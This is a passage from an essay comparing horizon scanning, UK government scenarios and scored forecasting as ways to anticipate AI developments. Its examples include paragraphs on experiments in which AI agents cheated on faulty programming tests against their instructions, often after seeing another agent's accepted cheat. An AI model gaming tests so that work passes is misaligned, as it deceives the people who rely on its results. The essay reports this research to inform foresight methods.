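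The financial threshold for a "catastrophe" is fairly low. Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion in damage, so a 20% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 20% chance of a million deaths. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under either of the first two, so adding the percentages would be wrong. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

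The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer such a survey, and each risk was rated by 34 to 163 specialists in that risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that specialists may give less accurate probabilities than practised forecasters. The ranking also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their three main concerns from the full list, but 20th by severity.

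This exercise would not be a horizon scan even if its probabilities were perfect, because experts could not add to its list of 24 risks. Every category came from published frameworks, so none was new to the literature. The categories are also so broad that they hide new developments. An expert who learned in October 2025 of a previously unknown way for AI systems to fail could at most have slightly raised the score of an existing category.

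A fixed list of categories is better for comparisons than the list of issues from a horizon scan. For example, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses the same 24 categories to compare the experts' concerns with what US federal documents cover. A horizon scan's list could not support this comparison because its issues change with each scan.

The next table shows which steps of the Sutherland procedure each exercise keeps.

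| Exercise | Who supplies the issues | Novelty scored | Discussion | Second private round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hereth and colleagues | Panel | Yes | Workshop | Yes, apparently after the group had agreed on the list |
| Cremer and Whittlestone (proposal) | Experts, for a chosen event | No | While drawing the graph | No |
| Reynolds and colleagues | Panel | No | Workshop | Yes |
| Ojanen and colleagues | Organisers | No | None | New questions |
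| Saeri and colleagues | Existing list | No | Written comments | Yes, two more rounds |

### Granularity and novelty in AI

An AI scan would need issues of similar scope. Hereth and colleagues told participants to avoid topics as broad as artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and gave joint human–AI decisions about military targets as an example of the right scope. Recent work on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, gives a fuller example.

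"Cheating that spreads between cooperating agents" is about the right scope for a horizon-scanning issue, while "misbehaving AI agents" would be too broad, since it covers everything from deleted files to deliberate deception. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The issue has a definite mechanism and a possible response, which is to test agents in groups as well as alone.

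A single experiment would be too narrow to be an issue. In one of Vaid's 17 experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. That result belongs in the summary of the issue as evidence.

The same paper shows why a scan needs assigned investigators. An enthusiast could truthfully write that the cheating carries over to new tasks, because 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record. An investigator would add that all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem in Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where no cheat was marked as accepted, and that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

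The test for novelty is harder to transfer. All five risks in the table of probabilities would almost certainly fail the conservation scan's 55% heard-of rule. Practically every AI specialist knows about AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example. The rule is meant to exclude familiar issues. Sutherland and colleagues conceded that the absence of recent funding cuts from the 2026 conservation list "may seem surprising", but the cuts were already happening and widely discussed. No conservationist will conclude from this that money doesn't matter, but people still argue about how serious the familiar AI risks are. If a published list left out biological weapons, someone could easily cite it as evidence that experts aren't worried about them. An AI scan should therefore come with a separate list of grave but familiar risks, and a ranking like that of Saeri and colleagues would do.

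The result also depends on who is asked whether they have heard of the issue. Vaid cites several other studies from 2026 in which cheating passed between agents, so a panel of AI safety researchers might reject the issue as already familiar even if most government officials had never heard of it. The organisers could also ask a few dozen officials, much as the conservation scanners surveyed conservation organisations in 2010.

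### Delays and hidden knowledge

The 2017 bioengineering scan took about twelve months to go from workshop to publication, the 2020 scan under eight months and the 2026 conservation scan under three. Hereth and colleagues took almost three and a half years. Their workshop was five months before ChatGPT's release. If "within five years" is counted from the workshop, more than two-thirds of that period had passed before the list appeared.

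Even a twelve-month publication delay is long in AI. Vaid reports that the use of groups of cooperating agents rose sharply during 2026. A panel that noticed the trend at a workshop in November 2025 and took a year to publish its warning would have done so in the same month as Vaid's experiments. The warning would have come out by February 2026 if the panel had worked as quickly as the latest conservation scan. Rules change quickly too. By the time Ojanen and colleagues published their survey on future-proof EU regulation, the European Commission had proposed loosening some of the rules.

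The simplest remedy is to publish the list within weeks of the workshop and the journal article later. Organisers could also run a scan every six months. The conservation scan runs on a very small budget, so the main obstacle would be the experts' time. Organisers would probably be tempted to save time by cutting the investigators' research, but that would be a mistake in a field with so much hype.

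Faster publication doesn't help scanners learn about work that is kept secret. AI companies test models before releasing them, so their staff may know about a new ability or failure months before anyone else. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that defence agencies may also classify their research. Ojanen and colleagues had only two respondents from industry in the first round and one in the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, used no proprietary information from AI laboratories. Conservation scanners have less trouble with secrecy, since few people have a reason to hide ecological changes such as a decline in seaweed.

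Confidential participation might help employees of AI companies contribute issues. A Sutherland-style scan already removes proposers' names, but this doesn't protect an employee whose issue could only have come from one company. Many employees have also signed agreements that forbid them to submit such issues, and investigators can't check a claim that has no public evidence.

It may work better to ask insiders whether they have heard of an issue, without asking them to reveal any details. The organisers could calculate the heard-of rate separately for company staff, and if most of them knew of an issue that hardly any outsiders had heard of, it would deserve a closer look. The group would need perhaps ten people from several companies, because the answers of two people are barely anonymous. Companies have an interest in keeping some issues off a list that regulators will read, so insiders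 shouldn't have enough votes to remove one. No AI scan appears to have tried any of this.

### AI as a scanning tool

Software can already do some of the reading in a horizon scan. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval*, built two tools for scans of new medical technology. One runs many news searches at once and removes duplicates. The other starts from at least three documents that a person has marked as relevant and ranks similar ones first. In tests, the second tool could in theory reduce manual reading by about 65% while still finding 95% of the relevant documents, if the reader knew exactly when to stop. With a practical stopping rule, the saving fell to about 20%.

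The missing 5% may matter more in a horizon scan than in most searches. A tool that looks for documents similar to those already found is most likely to miss the ones that resemble nothing else, which are the ones an exploratory scan is meant to find. The news tool has a related bias because it favours articles that appear in several searches.

Language models can also propose issues. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, asked five models for the ten main risks of AI in a specialty that treats lung disease with instruments such as bronchoscopes. The 50 answers fell into only eight groups, and at least four of the five models mentioned every group. No model ranked the loss of doctors' skills above third, although specialists had made it their top research priority in an earlier survey. The comparison is a little unfair because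 that survey was about the loss of skills. The overlap is more worrying for a scan, since five models that give much the same answers add little more than one. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* reports that every simulated Delphi panel of language models reached more agreement than a real panel of medical experts. This is a drawback for a scan, which depends on people noticing different things.

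Some participants already write issues with generative AI. While preparing for the 2026 conservation workshop, the organisers discovered two such issues and gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. This is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written issues, because two issues drawn at random from the short list of 35 would both have missed the final list about 32% of the time. The organisers may also have overlooked other AI-written issues.

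No established standard exists for disclosing the use of AI in horizon scanning. O'Keefe, Eastaugh and Marshall (2026), in *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*, propose 46 items that a scan should report, including details of the system, the reasons for using it and how people checked its output. They drew these from health research and public-sector guidance and have not yet validated them. Forty-six items is a lot for a panel of volunteers, but the submission form could include a box for "written with AI", as the score sheet already does for "heard of".

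## How it compares with UK government foresight and probabilistic forecasting

A government can prepare for new developments in AI by running a horizon scan, writing scenarios or asking forecasters for probabilities. In the UK, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) trains and helps officials to run scans and write scenarios. It treats both as parts of foresight, the wider set of methods for preparing decisions under uncertainty.

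### Foresight in the UK government

*The Futures Toolkit*, from the Government Office for Science, groups twelve tools under three questions. Horizon scanning falls under the first, "What is changing?", along with Delphi, driver mapping and two others. The second, "So what for our futures?", includes scenarios. The third, "Now what do we do?", covers policy stress-testing, road maps and backcasting, which starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead there.

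Sutherland combined Delphi and horizon scanning, which are both standard tools of government foresight. A Sutherland-style scan is a careful version of the toolkit's first stage and doesn't cover the later stages, where most of the other tools are used. The larger differences from government foresight are in who commissions the work, what it produces and who has to act on it.

GO-Science usually works for a policy team with a decision to make. The team and its experts first list the drivers of change, such as the cost of computing or public trust. In driver mapping, they place each driver on a grid by how much it matters to the policy and how uncertain its direction is. Important drivers that are fairly predictable go into every scenario. The scenarios differ on the critical uncertainties, which are important drivers that could go either way. Two critical uncertainties with two settings each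 give four scenarios. Five would give 32, too many to use, so the organisers have to pick a few combinations that make sense together.

GO-Science published scenarios for AI in October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit. For *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (Technology & Science Insights and Foresight, 2023), a GO-Science team consulted more than 50 experts and reviewed published research between April and September 2023. The experts' estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and the team did not claim that its sample was representative. It described five plausible versions of 2030 instead of giving a median estimate, which would have hidden the disagreement. The scenarios differ in what AI can do and in factors such as geopolitics, ownership, access, safety measures and public attitudes. In one, highly capable open-source models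 spread and cause harm that is hard to predict. In another, AI puts many people out of work, and in a third, AI falls short of expectations.

The scenarios are meant for testing policies. Suppose a department wants to license the few companies that own the most capable models. The plan could work if ownership stays concentrated, but would fail if anyone can download an equally capable model. The department can then change the plan or prepare a second one. The Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* describes GO-Science doing this kind of work with departments, often starting from the findings of a horizon scan.

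A set of scenarios is hard to evaluate, even in hindsight. If 2030 resembles one of the five, the other four can still be called plausible, and if it resembles none of them, the exercise may still have improved a policy. A vivid scenario can also seem more likely than it is. A scan's list of issues is hard to evaluate for similar reasons, but a reviewer can at least check how many of the issues emerged.

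Wintle and colleagues point out in their 2024 chapter that useful findings are more likely to go unused when researchers produce a scan on their own initiative rather than on commission, because it may be unclear who should put them into policy. CSER's bioengineering scans were of this kind. The chapter also cites Schultz's objection that officials who must base policy on evidence will struggle with a method that looks for issues before the evidence is available.

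Government scans can go unused too. In 2013 Jon Day, then chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, reviewed horizon scanning across departments. The Day Review recommended better central coordination and more involvement by the most senior officials, so that the work would reach people who could use it. The government then set up a horizon scanning programme, and *Horizon Scanning* (2014), a post on an official blog, announced a trial version of a toolkit for doing the analysis and giving it "real impact". But commissioning a scan doesn't guarantee that the government will respond to it. The 2023 AI paper has "not a statement of government policy" on every page and proposes no policies.

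### Forecasts that can be scored

A probabilistic forecast starts with a question that has a deadline and a resolution rule, which sets out in advance what will count as a yes. One tournament asked whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. Forecasters answer with a probability, and once the outcome is known anyone can calculate the Brier score:

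Brier score = (p − outcome)²

p is the probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Öcalan stayed in prison, so a 20% forecast would have scored 0.04. Many tournaments also add the squared error for the "no" answer, which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible score.

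The Brier score also rewards honesty, as *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) notes. Suppose that a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The score that this person should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 20% should therefore say 20% and expect a score of 0.16. Saying 50% to be safe would raise the expected score to 0.25, and saying 0% to look decisive would raise it to 0.20.

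A forecaster's score on one question is weak evidence of skill, because an event that a good forecaster puts at 20% will still happen one time in five. Telling two forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions. If the true chance is 20% each time, a person who always says 20% will beat one who always says 30% by an average of only 0.01 per question on the Brier score, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08. The expected gap reaches two standard errors after about 256 independent questions.

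Even a large set of suitability scores can't be checked against outcomes. If a panel gives an issue an average score of 600, no event would make that score right or wrong, because it reflects novelty and impact as well as likelihood. The 272-expert Delphi on AI risks did collect probabilities, but its categories are so broad that people in 2030 might disagree about which category a catastrophe belongs in.

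Forecasting has the opposite limitation, because a forecaster can assign a probability to a development only after someone has thought of it. In *Superforecasting*, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) advise organisations not to spend effort on predictions that are trivial or seemingly impossible. One of their examples of the seemingly impossible kind is predicting when the next game-changing technology will appear, which is close to what a horizon scan looks for.

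Within those limits, forecasting has a good record. In 2011 the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began a four-year tournament in which five university teams predicted political, economic and military events. The Good Judgment Project won. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The questions ranged from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea.

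*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which tests AI models on questions whose answers are not yet known. The leading models at the time were only about as accurate as the median forecast from a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience, and clearly less accurate than the median forecast of "superforecasters", people who had done consistently well in earlier tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that matched superforecasters on the same benchmark. The system did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better forecasts than the consensus alone.

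Such software makes forecasts much cheaper, so the choice of questions matters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also now regularly asks a large group of AI experts, along with superforecasters, to forecast AI's progress and effects. The organisers still have to write the questions, and a horizon scan would be one way to find new ones.

### Does the IDEA protocol beat prediction markets?

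The 2020 bioengineering scan used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which is related to Delphi. Participants make a private estimate, discuss it with the group and then make a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. Kemp and colleagues defend their method by writing that structured approaches such as Delphi and IDEA have been found to "outperform other forecasting methods, such as prediction markets". In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability.

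Kemp and colleagues cite *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017), which tested the IDEA protocol on geopolitical questions. It reports that IDEA "performed well relative to" both a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market. Some results were not statistically significant, and the study may have been too small to detect important effects. This is good evidence that IDEA can compete with a market, but it doesn't show that IDEA is better. Kemp and colleagues themselves use the more careful wording in their methods section.

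The protocol was developed in the IARPA tournament, and its first-year results depend heavily on the comparison used. In *The Intelligence Game*, Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues (2012) ran three groups in the US and four in Australia, each with six to ten people. They measured how much each method improved on the Brier score of a baseline, the unweighted average of other forecasters' estimates.

| Method | Improvement on the baseline | If the baseline scored 0.40 |
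|---|---|---|
| US groups | 10% | 0.36 |
| Prediction market run by the same team | 47% | 0.21 |
| Australian groups | 51% | 0.20 |

The Australian groups seem to have narrowly beaten the market, but on different questions, which the organisers had matched to the tournament's in timing, structure and context. If those questions were even slightly easier, that could explain the lead. The US groups answered questions from the tournament itself and did far worse than the market. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the Australian groups did better because they were more diverse, which is possible, but seven small groups are too few to tell.

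The evidence that the second round helps is better. In that first year, people who revised their estimates improved their scores by 23%. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues later pooled all four years, with 150 participants and 155 questions, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. They found that most people who changed their minds moved towards what actually happened. Those who commented and shared more material also had better scores, though they may simply be better forecasters. However, no group made a second estimate without a discussion in between, so the improvement could have come from thinking twice or from reading another week of news.

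A much larger experiment by Atanasov and colleagues (2017), reported in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, helps to explain when groups beat markets. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 events. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. With help from a weighting algorithm, teams were more accurate than the market. Atanasov told Penn Today, in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, that the weighting scheme gave more influence to people with a good record. The bioengineering scans give all participants equal weight. They can't weight by record because nobody knows which participants have been right before.

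The choice of method may matter less on simpler tasks. In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe had 227 people estimate ten factual percentages and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods. But the task gave participants no separate knowledge to share, and sharing such knowledge is the main reason to hold a discussion.

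### From probabilities to suitability scores

Even a clear win over prediction markets would only have shown an advantage in estimating probabilities, but some of the benefit should carry over to a scan. Discussion helps people notice that they have read a question differently. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found this useful for estimating quantities in natural resource management (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*), and scan participants can misread a summary in the same way. The plausibility part of a suitability score is also close to a probability.

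The other parts are harder to defend. Averaging works because individual errors fall on both sides of a true value and partly cancel out. A suitability score for agricultural gene drives has no true value, unlike a forecast of whether Öcalan would leave prison, so averaging the scores shows what the panel thinks but can't bring it closer to the truth. Wintle and colleagues also note in *The Intelligence Game* that the benefit of group interaction is clearer for quantitative judgements than for brainstorming and creative tasks. Finding new issues is partly a creative task. The tournament questions also usually resolved within a year, while many issues in a scan take five or ten years.

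The 2020 organisers decided against collecting uncertainty estimates and separate marks for each criterion, partly to limit the workload and partly to keep the results comparable with 2017's. This made their scores even harder to test. They also doubted that experts can judge their own uncertainty. There is some support for this doubt, since Hanea, Burgman and colleagues found little sign that participants who gave narrower ranges were more accurate.

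But participants in IDEA give ranges mainly so that they think of reasons on both sides before making a best guess. They give the highest plausible probability first, then the lowest, then the best guess. This could improve the best guess even if the ranges are poor. A chapter in Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022) lists "failing to elicit or account for uncertainty" among the ways people misuse experts, so his own circle seems divided on this.

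Workload is a stronger objection to separate marks in the first round than in the second. Giving three marks to each of 83 issues would have meant 249 marks per person. Participants could have given each issue a single mark in the first round, then three separate marks to each of the 41 shortlisted issues in the second, for 123 marks in that round. The organisers could still have combined the separate marks into one score to compare with 2017, and a reviewer could now check whether the issues the panel found most plausible were the ones that emerged.

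### One issue in three methods

Cheating that spreads between cooperating AI agents, the example used earlier for granularity, shows what each method adds.

A horizon scan would present the issue in a paragraph summarising Vaid's experiments, the investigators' caveats and the case for testing agents in groups. The panel might give it an average score of 640 and publish it. Readers would then know that the problem exists, but not how likely it is to cause harm or what to do about it.

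A GO-Science team would treat the issue as an uncertainty about whether groups of agents correct one another's bad behaviour or copy it. The team could combine this with a second uncertainty, such as whether public services come to depend on agents. Suppose a department plans to test each agent separately before buying it. This works well enough if agents correct one another. If they copy one another, agents that passed alone may cheat together, and the damage would be greatest where a service can no longer run without them. The department might decide to test agents in groups and keep enough staff to take over, which it can do without knowing which scenario is more likely. The 2023 AI paper listed the effects of combining AI systems among the things a quantitative forecast may miss, at a time when a single agent often got stuck in a loop.

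A forecaster would need a much narrower question, such as "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI publish a test of whether its agents cheat more after seeing another agent cheat?" The answer is yes if an official document gives the rate of cheating both with and without such exposure. In January 2028, a forecaster who said 20% would get a Brier score of 0.64 if the answer was yes or 0.04 if it was no. But the question is about what companies publish, and a company could find the problem and not report it. A question about actual losses would be closer to what matters, but it might resolve as no because nobody traced a loss to the agents.

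| | Horizon scan | Scenarios | Probabilistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Issues from a varied panel | Drivers and critical uncertainties for a policy | A dated question with a resolution rule |
| Output | A list of short summaries | A few contrasting futures | A probability |
| Check | Later review of listed and rejected issues | Whether policies hold up in each future | Brier score over many questions |
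| Typical failure | Nobody has to act on the list | A vivid story seems likelier than it is | A precise answer to a minor question |

It seems natural for a department to scan for issues first, then use scenarios to see which policies an issue could upset, and then use forecasts to track whether it is getting closer. Wintle and colleagues' 2024 chapter also describes scanning as a first step, followed by other foresight tools. The argument for this sequence is mostly common sense, though, since none of the studies above compares it with a single method. Using all three methods also takes longer, which is a serious drawback in AI, and an issue missed in the scan may never reach the later stages. A department that already knows its problem, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, can go straight to scenarios or forecasts.

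Forecasting could also be used much earlier, to test the scan itself. The organisers could write two dated questions for every issue on the long list, including those the panel later rejects. For the 2020 scan this would have produced 166 questions, slightly more than the IDEA groups answered in four years. If events connected with the published issues happened no more often than those connected with the rejected ones, the panel would have reason to doubt its selection. The participants' own forecasts would show who judges plausibility well, and forecasting software could supply a second set for comparison at little cost. Most questions would have to cover the first year or two, so they would test whether an issue had started to develop rather than whether it became important.
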